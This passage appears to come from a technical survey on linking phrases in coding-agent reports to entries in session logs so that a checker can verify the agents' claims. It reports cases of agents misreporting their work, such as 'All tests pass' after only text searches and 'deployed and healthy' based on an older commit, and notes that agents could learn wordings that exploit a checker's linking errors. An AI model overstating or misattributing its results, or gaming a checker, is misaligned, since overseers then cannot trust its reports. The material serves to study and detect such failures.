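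In the same paper, a second system called ArTEMiS uses a language model to find the components a document mentions, their alternative names and the lines where they appear. A program then compares these names with those in the architecture model by spelling and meaning, and creates a link if any similarity score exceeds a threshold. With GPT-5, ArTEMiS averaged an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the older rules that TransArC used for this step. It found more of the correct links (recall of 0.85 against 0.77) but made more false ones (precision of 0.81 against 0.87).

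Fuchss and colleagues then used ArTEMiS inside TransArC to link documentation to code. Average F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.85 with hand-made architecture models but was only 0.74 with ExArch's lists. The quality of the candidate list affected F1 more than the choice of matching method did.

The language models in ArTEMiS often gave wrong line numbers, even when the text included the correct numbers. Fuchss and colleagues instead had the model copy each line, and used a program to find it in the document. A checker could find log entries the same way, but the copied text would have to include the call's identifier, because repeated runs of a command can produce identical lines.

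### Giving a language model every candidate

A language model can also do the linking itself. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tests this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3-mini on two open-source projects that were too new to be in the models' training data. Each model receives one section of documentation and a list of all the candidate classes, functions and settings, including their code. It returns every candidate that the section relates to, with an explanation.

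| | Crawl4AI | Unity Catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation sections | 112 | 32 |
| Candidates | 29 | 76 |
| Correct links | 645 | 155 |
| F1, best language model | 79.4% | 80.4% |
| F1, best older method | 54.2% | 69.3% |

The older methods compared words, or numerical representations of the text and code. Alor and colleagues gave these methods an advantage by choosing each one's threshold to give the best result on the test data, but the language models still did much better. All three language models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well score higher.

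Many of the false links came from assumptions based on names or from overgeneralizing about how software is organized. A model could make the same mistake with "the config" by choosing `config/app.yaml` because applications usually have a main config file. The log would show that the agent read that file without editing it, but a model relying on general knowledge may not give this enough weight.

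The models' explanations were less reliable than their links. More than 97% of the explanations were at least partly correct, but between 43% and 71% were fully correct, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a link is right.

The models also had to trace connections through several pieces of code, for example when a document describes a setting that one function reads and another uses. They got the end of the chain wrong in less than 2% of cases, but identified the intermediate steps exactly in only 13% to 80%. A checker needs such a chain to confirm that "the config" is the one the auth test uses, because the test may load the file through a helper function.

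Alor and colleagues excluded documentation sections that had no link to the code, so every section in the test had at least one correct answer. A checker needs to be able to answer "none", but the results don't show how often a model would invent a link instead.

### What is different about agent logs

Agent reports are in some ways easier to link than documentation. The example session has a list of 14 candidate artifacts, while ARCLIN had 23,857 candidate APIs. Even a list with hundreds of entries can fit in a single prompt. The checker also has each candidate's type, such as file, test or edit, and a log of what the agent did with it. RecoDoc and ARCLIN had no comparable record of what a writer had been working on.

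A checker also doesn't need to maintain a general database of software, because it can build a list from the session and the repository whenever the log is available. Baker depended on such a database, and according to its project page, the server no longer works and the database is no longer accessible.

RecoDoc also relies on a method's class appearing somewhere near the method's name. This is reasonable for documentation, which is written for readers who don't know the code, but not for agent reports. An agent has the whole log in its context and may never name the file it means. A checker that followed RecoDoc's strict rule and used only the text of the report would leave "the config" in Report A unlinked. To link it, a checker has to treat the log as part of the context.

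The published names in an API are fairly stable, while an agent can create, rename and delete files within minutes. If an agent renames `client.py` to `http_client.py` and creates a new `client.py`, the name `client.py` refers to different files before and after the rename. A score based only on the final names would favor the new file, even for a sentence about work the agent did earlier. The checker should use the names that applied at the point in the log that the sentence describes.

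ARCLIN's results suggest that a linker trained on one kind of text may not work as well on another. When Huo and colleagues trained it on one library and tested it on another, F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.77. A linker for agent reports would probably need training examples from several projects and kinds of task. Popularity, which ANACE uses, helps little with a project's private files.

Agent logs often include stack traces, and each function in a trace becomes a candidate. Dagenais and Robillard left stack traces out of their evaluation because one trace can contain more than a hundred code-like names. If the agent reports "I fixed the connect function", several functions in the trace may have "connect" in their names, most of them in libraries the agent never opened. The checker can give a function that appears only in a trace an activity score of zero but keep it on the list in case the agent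 meant it.

None of these studies tested agent reports, so the best combination of methods is uncertain. A reasonable design would look up exact paths directly and pass other phrases to a language model, with the full candidate list and "none" as an option. The model would return an artifact's identifier, and a program would confirm that it is on the list. The weighted score could then be used to check the model's choice. If a different artifact scored highest, the checker would keep both candidates and see whether the choice between them changes the verdict.

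## Linking descriptions to command runs, errors and changes

Some phrases in a report, such as "the earlier error", "the last run" and "the change that broke login", describe an artifact by when it happened, how it turned out or what it caused, without using any part of its name. Comparing names doesn't help, since every error on the list matches the word "error" equally well. The checker has to search the log for entries that fit the description.

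### Turning a description into a query

*Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Andreas, Bufe and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant for calendars and similar tasks that treats phrases such as "the Thursday meeting" as queries over a record of every computation it has carried out for the user. It turns this phrase into a call to a function named `refer`, with one condition on the type (an event) and another on a property (a date that falls on a Thursday). A condition can also concern an item's role, so "the month" finds a value that an earlier call used as its month. If several items satisfy the conditions, the function returns the most salient one, usually the one closest in the record to the user's previous request. Adding explicit references reduced a trained model's error rate by 5.9% overall, and by 10.9% on requests that referred to an earlier turn.

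A checker can search an agent's log in a similar way, by type, time, outcome and causal relation. The table shows how this works for phrases written after L7 in the example session.

| Phrase | Type | Time | Outcome | Relation | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the last run" | command run | latest | any | – | L7 |
| "the last clean run" | command run | latest | no failures | – | L4 |
| "the failure just before I raised the timeout" | command run | latest before L6 | failed | – | L5 |
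| "the rerun after the port fix" | command run | first after L3 | any | repeats an earlier run | L4 |
| "the earlier error" | error | before L7 | – | – | L2 and L5 |
| "the change that fixed login" | edit | between L2 and L4 | – | made `test_login` pass | L3 |

As with names, the checker should leave what the claim asserts out of the query. For "the last run passed", it should search only for "the last run". This matches L7, which did not pass, so the claim is false. If the checker adds "passed" to the query, it finds L4, an earlier run that passed, and wrongly accepts the claim.

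Words such as "first" and "last" also depend on which set the agent is counting. L7 is the last run of any test command, but the last run of the whole suite is L5. If the previous sentence was about the suite, "the last run" probably means L5. The query may also have no match. *EMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in agents that play games, includes questions about the first, second, third or last step with a given action. The correct answer is "not answerable" when no such step exists.

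A log entry can be of the right kind but describe the wrong version of the work. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 12 credited a real result or piece of work to the wrong version of an artifact. In one case, the agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the successful health check was for an older commit. A query for the latest health check would find that entry and seem to confirm the claim. The checker therefore needs to match the version of the code as well as the time of the run.

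### "The earlier error is gone"

Suppose the agent writes "The earlier error is gone" after L7. "The earlier error" could mean the ConnectionError at L2 or the TimeoutError at L5. The claim is true of the ConnectionError, which did not return after the port fix, but false of the TimeoutError, which came back at L7.

A reader can't use the word "gone" to decide which error the agent means, because that would assume the claim is true. The word does suggest that "the earlier error" refers to a recurring type of error, since any single occurrence is already in the past. On that reading, the TimeoutError is both an earlier error and the latest one. This slightly favors the ConnectionError, because writers often say "the earlier error" to contrast it with a different, later one. But "earlier" could also mean "before my last change", which would fit the TimeoutError.

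The surrounding text is better evidence. Compare two versions of the report:

- "The billing test still times out, but the earlier error is gone."
- "I raised the client's timeout and reran the billing test. The earlier error is gone."

In the version with "but", the agent contrasts the timeout with another error, so "the earlier error" means the ConnectionError and the claim is true. In the other version, the topic is the billing test, so the phrase means the TimeoutError and the claim is false. If the report contains only "The earlier error is gone", the phrase could mean either error, and the checker should return "undecided".

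Even with the right link, the checker could accept a false claim if it searches for the exact text of the L5 message. If the two timeout messages give different numbers of seconds, that search finds nothing after the edit. The checker should search for the message's template instead.

### Finding a change by its effect

Test results can show which edit the agent means by "the change that fixed login". `test_login` failed at L2 and passed at L4, and the agent made only one edit between those runs, at L3. If the agent had made several edits, the checker could restore the code as it was after each one and rerun the test.

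"The change that broke login" matches nothing in the example session, because `test_login` was failing before the agent's first edit. The change may be in the repository's history or outside the repository, for example if someone moved the database to another port.

SZZ methods, the usual tools for finding the commit that caused a bug (the bug-inducing commit), start from the commit that fixed it. They run `git blame` on the lines the fix changed to find the earlier commits that last changed those lines. Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, explain that this can miss the cause when it lies in different code from the fix. For example, a commit may rename a function while one of its callers still uses the old name. The fix corrects that caller, whose history doesn't lead back to the renaming.

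Kondo and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, a repository and the details of a fix. They removed clues to the answer from the fix's commit message and let the agent decide how to search. On 79 bugs in Java projects, it reached an F1 of 0.771, compared with 0.696 for the best of ten existing methods. In about 80% of runs, it first searched the history and then inspected individual commits. Only 1.3% of its Git commands were `git blame`. Removing every commit message from the repositories lowered F1 to 0.751, a drop that was not statistically significant, but the agent needed a third more tool calls.

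For 22 bugs, Claude Code's answer differed from the recorded answer in at least one of three runs. Kondo and colleagues examined these bugs and found that the agent was wrong on six and the recorded answer on seven. The other nine had ambiguous or incomplete answers. In four of these, one commit had introduced a hidden fault and a later commit had triggered it by changing how the program used the code.

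An agent that writes "the change that broke login" could mean either the triggering commit or the earlier one. The triggering commit seems the more natural reading, because login worked until then. A test would also identify that commit, since in all four cases a test passed before it and failed after it. But "the commit that introduced the bug" could well mean the earlier one.

After Kondo and colleagues corrected four answers and removed 12 unclear cases, the agent's F1 rose to 0.938. The new score probably overstates the agent's accuracy somewhat, because they re-examined only the bugs where it had disagreed with the recorded answer.

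### Causes within a long session

A report may also refer to a mistake in the agent's own work, as in "the step where this went wrong". Researchers studying failed sessions look for the earliest decisive error. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) defines a step as a decisive error if replacing it with some other step, and leaving everything before it unchanged, would turn the failure into a success.

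People can apply this definition fairly consistently. Wang, Xie and Huo had two annotators mark the earliest decisive error in 102 failed coding sessions. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In a sample of 30 sessions, the annotators then replaced the marked step with a corrected one and let the agent continue. All 30 sessions succeeded.

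Programs are much less reliable at finding the step where the decisive error occurred. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed sessions in which that error came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of sessions, and their own method found it in 24.1%.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) presents a newer method that works backward from the final result. It follows handoffs between agents, along with distinctive numbers, names and quoted text that recur in different steps. In the example session, L2 and L3 can be linked in a similar way because both mention port 5433. With two inexpensive models, the method found the exact step in 22% and 24% of the LongRCA sessions. On a benchmark with shorter sessions, it scored between 45% and 47% with three models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5.

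"The change that fixed login" is easier to resolve than these results might suggest, because it names a test whose results narrow down the possible edits. For "the mistake that caused all this", the checker has only the final failure to work from, so a link to a single step will often be wrong.

### RepoRef

Fuchs and colleagues tested how well agents resolve the descriptions developers use with one another. Their benchmark, RepoRef, contains 400 segments of developer chat linked to 92 repositories. In each segment, one message refers indirectly to an issue, pull request or commit on GitHub, and the agent has to find that item.

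Fuchs and colleagues started with real messages that contained a direct link, so they knew which item each message referred to. A language model selected the relevant part of the conversation and rewrote the message without the link. For example, "I opened [link] for this" could become "I opened a ticket for this". The rewriting doesn't seem to have affected the difficulty much. In a test on 100 examples, Gemini 3 Flash found the right item for 77% of the rewritten messages, and for 75% when a placeholder such as "<ISSUE>" replaced the link.

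The researchers then removed ambiguous examples in two steps. First, a model rated how well each conversation matched its linked item, and they discarded conversations with low ratings. Next, they retrieved similar items from the same repository and had a model compare each with the linked item, without telling it which one was linked. They discarded the conversation if another item fitted it at least as well. About 2,000 of 2,600 conversations passed, and the researchers chose 400 of these to cover different kinds of difficulty.

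Each agent had 22 read-only tools for searching and reading GitHub, and could make up to ten tool calls. All the models in the table except Claude Opus 4.7 ran in the same simple loop of reasoning and tool calls.

| Model | Correct overall | Share of failures in which the right item never appeared | Correct once the item appeared | Correct on commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% | 21.3% |
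| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 63.3% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.3% | 86.8% | 90.7% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 54.0% | 92.4% | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 79.9% | 80.9% | 19.1% |

Two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, found only 4.0% and 1.5% of the items, respectively. Of the examples, 18.5% were not solved by any model. Fuchs and colleagues inspected 50 of these, and in every case the evidence still pointed to the linked item.

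Most failures happened during the search. When the right item appeared in the results, every model in the table except GPT-5 mini chose it in 87% to 91% of cases. On a subset of 280 examples, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy also rose with more searching, from 23% with one tool call to 64% with six and 74% with 16.

Commits were the hardest items to find. They contain less descriptive text than issues and pull requests, and an agent often has to read the code changes to confirm a match. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found more than twice as many commits as Gemini 3 Flash, even though it scored lower overall. The agent in Kondo and colleagues' study did much better on commits, but it had a local copy of the repository's history and the full details of the fix.

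Checking answers against simple conditions could have caught many of the wrong ones. Fuchs and colleagues compared each answer with details implied by the conversation, such as the item's type, date, author and open or closed status. For the six models in the table other than Opus 4.7, these details ruled out 28% to 45% of the wrong answers. In one case, a developer mentioned "that commit from last week" and Gemini 3 Flash returned a pull request. When a model chooses a log entry, a checker can test it in the same way against the type and time conditions in the model's query.

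All of these models were available by May 2026, and more recent ones would probably score higher.

### How a session log differs

RepoRef's agents could reach GitHub only through tool calls, while a checker can list every entry in a session log. The checker therefore won't miss the right entry because of a badly worded search, although it still can if the output is truncated or the candidate list is incomplete. If finding the item were the only difficulty, RepoRef's results would suggest that a good model chooses correctly about nine times in ten.

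That estimate is probably too high for agent reports. The items RepoRef's agents found were probably easier to identify than the ones they missed, and Fuchs and colleagues had already removed the ambiguous examples. But a log may contain five runs of the same command that differ only in position and output. Every message in RepoRef also refers to a real item, whereas an agent may report a run that never happened.

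Long logs are difficult even when the model has all the text. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about the order of events, their causes and the changing state of the environment in agent logs from several fields, including software engineering. GPT-5.2 answered 72% correctly. Systems that compressed the log or retrieved passages by similarity often did worse than a model that received the whole log. Zhao and colleagues' own system, which records how steps depend on one another, did better than the strongest existing memory system they tested.

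Similarity search is especially unsuitable for "the earlier error". It can find entries that contain error messages, but the text of an error message doesn't show whether another error came later. The checker needs the entry numbers for that.

### Matching claims from real sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used rules to match their 20,641 claims to log entries, picking the first entry that contains the file or command named in the claim. A language model judged the claims that the rules couldn't match. The rules decided 45.2% of the verdicts and the model 52.8%.

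The first command that matches a description is often the wrong run. Suppose Report A had ended "`test_login` now passes". The first command containing `test_login` is the failing run at L2, but the claim is about the run at L4. Agents often run a test, see it fail, fix the code and run the test again, and their reports usually describe the result after the fix.

Always choosing the last match would fail in other cases. It would link "`test_login` was failing" to the passing run at L4. It would also miss the full-suite run at L5, whose command doesn't contain `test_login`. The checker has to use the claim's tense and words such as "now" to decide which run the claim refers to.

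A similar problem affects claims that the agent did not do something. The rules count such a claim as supported if no log entry touches the named target. If reading a file counts as touching it, the rules would reject "I did not modify `config/app.yaml`", because the agent read that file at L1. The query should match only edits.

The choice of run matters less for the study's main measure, omission, which is the share of a log that the report doesn't mention:

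omission = 1 − (log entries matched by at least one claim) / (all log entries)

Across 5,115 sessions, omission averaged 0.906, with a median of 0.949. The first-match rule could make omission look slightly too high. If a report says that `test_login` failed at first and now passes, the rule links both claims to L2. That gives an omission of 6/7 for the example session, compared with 5/7 if the rule linked one claim to L2 and the other to L4. But the median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so most actions would go unmentioned even with perfect matching.

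In another test, a model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone, with an average F1 of 0.20. A phrase such as "the last run" may therefore be the report's only mention of that run, and the checker often has to look in the log for more detail.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked the language model's verdicts on 99 claims. A person who couldn't see the verdicts decided whether any action in the log supported each claim.

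| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Given how often each answered "supported", they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Kappa measures the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

This is weak agreement, and the model's errors mostly favored the agent. The model judged 67% of the claims supported, compared with 36% for the person. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, and they treat it as a lower bound.

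The study doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong log entries or misread the right ones. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass", but the only commands it had run were text searches through test files. A checker that accepted this claim because it mistook a search for a test run would be making a linking error. If it found that no tests had run but accepted the claim anyway, it would be making a judging error. The verdict would be the same in both cases, so annotators would have to record the correct log entry for each claim, as well as the correct verdict, to tell the errors apart. The sample also leaves out claims that the rules had matched, so it gives no error rate for the first-match rule.

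More recent results on the same collection of sessions are much better. Yang and colleagues tested their checker, FaithDetector, on 2,356 claims. It used GPT-6 Astra with instructions covering common errors, such as crediting a result to the wrong object or version. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.1% and caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same model with a simple request to find unfaithful claims reached 80.4% and caught 60%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the kappa of 0.185, which came from a small sample containing only claims that the rules couldn't place. Yang and colleagues also scored only whether the checker flagged the right claims, so their results don't show how often it had consulted the right log entry.

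## How a wrong link changes the verdict

A wrong link can still produce a correct verdict, depending on the kind of claim and which artifact the checker looks at instead.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose an agent says that property *P* is true of artifact *r*, but the checker links the agent's reference to a different artifact, *s*. The checker then tests whether *P* is true of *s*. Its verdict is right only if *P* is true of both artifacts or of neither.

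The table shows the four combinations for the last claim in each report. In every row, the checker linked "that test" to the wrong test or the wrong run.

| Claim | Truth | What the checker looks at | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A: `test_login` now passes | true | another test that passed at L5 | supported | right, from the wrong evidence |
| Report A: `test_login` now passes | true | `test_invoice`, which failed at L7 | contradicted | false penalty |
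| Report B: `test_invoice` now passes | false | `test_login`, which passed at L4 | supported | false credit |
| Report B: `test_invoice` now passes | false | the first run of `test_login`, which failed at L2 | contradicted | right, from the wrong evidence |

A correct verdict based on the wrong evidence is still a problem if anyone reads the evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence that describes Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A program shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", and a search finds John Miller, who designs buildings. Both the short claim and the original sentence can be supported, so the verdict is right, but a fact-checking system that cites John Miller gives an absurd reason for it.

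Their comparison of short and fuller claims, described earlier, found this pattern in 7.0% to 9.8% of claims, depending on the extraction method and search engine. Not all of these cases involve a wrong person or thing, because the evidence may only have left out a detail.

Two log events with the same name can be easy to confuse. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), a study of how coding agents interpret evidence, warns that when a function is called several times at once, the result of one call does not apply to the others just because they share a name. It also warns that starting a test runner does not prove that the intended test function ran.

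### Claims for which wrong links favor one verdict

A wrong link is especially likely to make a checker accept a negative claim. Suppose an agent edits `config/test.yaml` and then writes "I did not touch the config", and the context shows that "the config" means that file. The claim is false, but a checker that links "the config" to `config/app.yaml` finds that the agent only read `config/app.yaml` and accepts the claim.

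Most other wrong links would also make a false denial look true, because an agent leaves most files alone. Suppose a repository has 200 files and the agent edited two of them. If it denies editing one of the two, 198 of the 199 possible wrong links would make the denial look true. Links to those 198 files would also make a true claim such as "I edited the config" look false. Real linking errors are less random, because checkers mostly confuse files with similar names, and an agent may well edit several similar files in one session.

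Agents make few negative claims, but a user may rely heavily on those claims. A user who reads "I did not change the production settings" has little reason to inspect those settings.

The verdict on a claim about "all" the members of a set depends on which members the checker includes. For "all the billing tests pass", leaving out a billing test that failed can make a false claim look true, but leaving out tests can't make a true claim look false. Including extra tests can only cause the opposite error, making a true claim look false because one of the extra tests failed. In the extreme case, the set is empty. Python's `all()` returns `True` for an empty list, so a checker that finds no migration tests could mark "all the migration tests pass" as supported.

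Yang and colleagues describe a task to replace text boxes with a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent updated a form component and the backend, the build passed, and the agent reported "All changes are in place." But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used text boxes. A checker that took "all changes" to mean the edits in the log would find them all in place. To catch the error, it has to take the phrase to mean all the changes the user requested.

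In another case, an agent reported "7 locations updated" after adding a tooltip to a web interface. One of the seven was a button on a chart, where the agent had imported the tooltip component but never displayed it. A checker would count the button if it took "locations" to mean files that import the component, but not if it took the word to mean places where the tooltip appears.

### Accepting anything that fits

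A checker can also skip the choice of referent and accept a claim if anything in the log fits it. A true claim always passes this check if the right artifact is in the log, but a false claim also passes whenever some other artifact fits. If three other candidates each have an independent 60% chance of fitting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. At the end of Report B, any of the 41 tests that passed at L5 would fit the claim.

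Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, rechecked ten claims by an agent that it had fixed a particular file on a live platform. They found the code pattern the agent described for six claims when they searched only the named file, and for eight when they searched the whole codebase. The two extra matches were in `admin.py` instead of `mention_service.py`, and in `webhook_probe.py` instead of `webhook_delivery.py`.

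The code alone could not show whether the agent had changed the wrong file or changed the right file and then reported the wrong name. If the agent changed the wrong file, the loose search counts a fix that is missing from the file that needs it. If it only reported the wrong name, the strict search marks the agent as failing even though it did the work. For another claim, about `database.py`, the pattern was in a file of that name in a directory the search didn't cover. Ten claims are too few for a reliable rate, and Lei and Lei operate the agent they were checking.

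*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024), the larger study, covers biographies of people who share a name. In one, a language model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the year of death is that of another Dick Hanley, from American football. FActScore, a widely used measure, splits a text into single facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. Each fact in this biography is supported by one of the two men's pages, so the text scores 100%.

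Chiang and Lee proposed a stricter measure, D-FActScore. It groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, links each group to the page that fits it best, and checks the whole group against that page alone. A checker of agent reports can do the same by resolving coreference first and then linking each group of phrases to one artifact. The table gives the average share of facts that human annotators judged to be supported in 100 biographies from each model.

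| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored 2.9 points above Tulu on the loose measure and 4.8 points below it on the strict one. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the pages it received but worse at keeping the people distinct. Training on the loose measure could therefore reward a model for mixing people up. The models are old, but the flaw is in the measure and would affect a report such as "The billing test was timing out. It now passes." Each sentence is true of some test in the example session, but no single test fits both.

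A checker that commits to the wrong referent can reach the wrong verdict. Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos (2023), in *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue*, used a coreference program to replace references in conversational claims before checking them against Wikipedia. The share of relevant articles that the system found rose from 56.9% to 67.0%, but the share of evidence sentences it found fell from 44.1% to 42.7%, and the accuracy of its verdicts fell from 54.2% to 53.9%. They attribute these small losses to wrong referents, which led the system to choose the most similar sentence from the wrong article.

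### Calculating the error rates

Three quantities determine how often linking errors produce wrong verdicts:

- *e* is the share of claims that the checker links to the wrong artifact.
- *a* is the probability that *P* holds of the wrong artifact when the claim is true.
- *b* is the probability that *P* holds of the wrong artifact when the claim is false.

Assume that *e* is the same for true and false claims, and that the checker judges perfectly once it has chosen an artifact. It then penalizes a true claim only if the link is wrong and *P* does not hold of the wrong artifact. It credits a false claim only if the link is wrong and *P* does hold:

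false penalty rate = e(1 − a)

false credit rate = eb

The checker therefore supports a share 1 − e(1 − a) of true claims and a share eb of false ones. The gap between these shares measures how well its verdicts separate true claims from false ones:

gap = 1 − e(1 − a) − eb = 1 − e(1 − a + b)

The gap is 1 when there are no linking errors. As an example with invented numbers, let *e* = 0.10 and *a* = *b* = 0.6, and suppose 80 of 100 claims are true.

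| | Supported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| 80 true claims | 76.8 | 3.2 |
| 20 false claims | 1.2 | 18.8 |

On average, the checker penalizes 22 of 100 claims, and 3.2 of those penalties (about 15%) are undeserved. Ten links are wrong, but only 4.4 verdicts are, because the other 5.6 wrong links lead to the right verdict by luck. A developer who measured only verdict accuracy would see 95.6% and could easily underestimate the linking problem.

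As agents become more honest, a larger share of the penalties is undeserved. If 95 of the 100 claims are true, the same checker penalizes 3.8 true claims and 4.7 false ones, so about 45% of its penalties are undeserved.

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the kind of claim. The next table keeps *e* at 0.10 and uses invented values for the rest.

| Claim | *a* | *b* | False penalty | False credit | Gap |
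|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The test passes" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4% | 6% | 0.90 |
| "I did not edit the file" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.90 |
| "I edited the file" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| "That test passes", with two tests that had opposite results | 0 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |

Whenever *a* equals *b*, the gap is 1 − *e*, because what the checker finds at the wrong artifact is unrelated to whether the claim is true. The bottom row is worse because every wrong link reverses the verdict, as happens in Reports A and B if the checker confuses `test_login` with `test_invoice`.

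### From verdicts to rewards

That one confusion can reverse the ranking of the two reports. Each report contains three claims. Under the formula F/(T+1), Report A should score 3/4 = 0.75 and Report B 2/4 = 0.50. If the checker confuses the two tests in the final claims, Report A scores 0.50 and Report B scores 0.75, so training would favor the report with the false claim.

Over many reports, the effect depends on the gap, which equals 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Statisticians call this Youden's index. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt with the average for the same task. This cancels any reward that right and wrong attempts receive equally, leaving a signal proportional to the gap. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar result and shows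 that learning goes in the wrong direction if the index is negative. These results are for yes-or-no rewards, so they are only a guide for a reward that counts several claims.

A gap of 0.90 should therefore slow learning a little without misdirecting it, provided the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when they flipped none. Other models and training setups tolerated much less noise.

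Linking errors are probably systematic. A checker that always takes "the config" to mean `config/app.yaml` will repeat the mistake in every attempt at a task, and an agent could learn which wordings get a better verdict because of it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors a model can learn to trigger do much more harm than random ones.

The direction of the errors also matters. In code-generation experiments with the index at 0.3, a model scored 20.8 with a clean reward, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. The denials and the "I edited" claims in the table above have the same gap, but this evidence suggests that errors on the denials would do more damage.

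### When the agent makes the wrong link

The agent itself may attach a real result to the wrong artifact. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 false or unsupported claims into four categories, with some claims belonging to more than one. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected it.

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | reporting "Done" after pushing a branch to the wrong repository |
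| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | reporting 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | naming a cause for silent audio that no test had isolated |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | crediting an edit to the wrong part of the interface |

These shares describe errors that users noticed, which may differ from the errors in reports generally. To measure how common false and unsupported claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 reports. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one such claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

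Of the 28 misattributed claims, three gave the wrong source for some information, 13 credited work or results to the wrong object, and 12 credited them to the wrong version.

The case labeled r6761 includes two of these errors. A user pasted the HTML of a card from a web interface and asked for the card to show the reason for an error directly, instead of only in a tooltip. The agent identified the HTML as part of the model selector that new users see, but it came from a different component, in `providers.js`. The agent then edited a list on the settings page, which left the card unchanged, but reported that the reason would now appear in the card.

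Suppose a checker receives the claim "The error reason now appears below the model ID in the card." If it searches the log for an edit that displays an error reason below a model ID, it will find the edit to the settings page and accept the claim. To reject it, the checker has to identify the card from the HTML that the user pasted, then look for an edit to that component.

The production deployment mentioned earlier, case r4587, is similar because the healthy result in the log was for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the build with the fix had not started.

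In both cases, the agent's mistake started from something that had the reported property. So for claims like these, *b* is close to 1, and nearly every link to the agent's mistaken evidence produces false credit. The linking error rate *e* is probably also higher than usual, because whatever confused the agent, such as two components with similar HTML, can also confuse the checker.

FaithDetector's instructions cover this kind of error and the other categories. The table compares FaithDetector with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims. The counts are calculated from the percentages Yang and colleagues published.

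| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Share of flags that were undeserved | 9% | 21% |
| Gap between faithful and unfaithful claims | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The gap here reflects judging errors as well as linking errors. In one false alarm, an agent reported that `npm install` created `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The annotators accepted this evidence, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because no later step had confirmed that the file existed. It had identified the right command and file, so a better link would not have helped. The results don't show how many of the 63 missed claims were misattributions.

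### Rerunning the checker with hand-made links

To separate the two kinds of error, researchers can supply the correct links and see which verdicts change:

1. Two annotators independently record the artifact that each phrase refers to, or "none" or "unclear", and the correct verdict on each claim.
2. The checker processes the reports as usual, and the researchers save its links and verdicts.
3. The checker processes the same reports again with the annotators' links in place of its own. Nothing else changes.
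4. The researchers compare the two sets of verdicts with the annotators' verdicts.

| Verdict with the checker's own links | Verdict with hand-made links | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | a linking error |
| wrong | wrong | a judging error or missing evidence, perhaps as well as a wrong link |
| right | right | a correct link, or a wrong link that did no harm |
| right | wrong | two errors that had canceled each other out |

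Comparing the checker's links with the annotators' shows which explanation applies in the third row and gives direct estimates of *e*, *a* and *b*. Phrases that the annotators marked "unclear" need a separate count because they have no agreed link.

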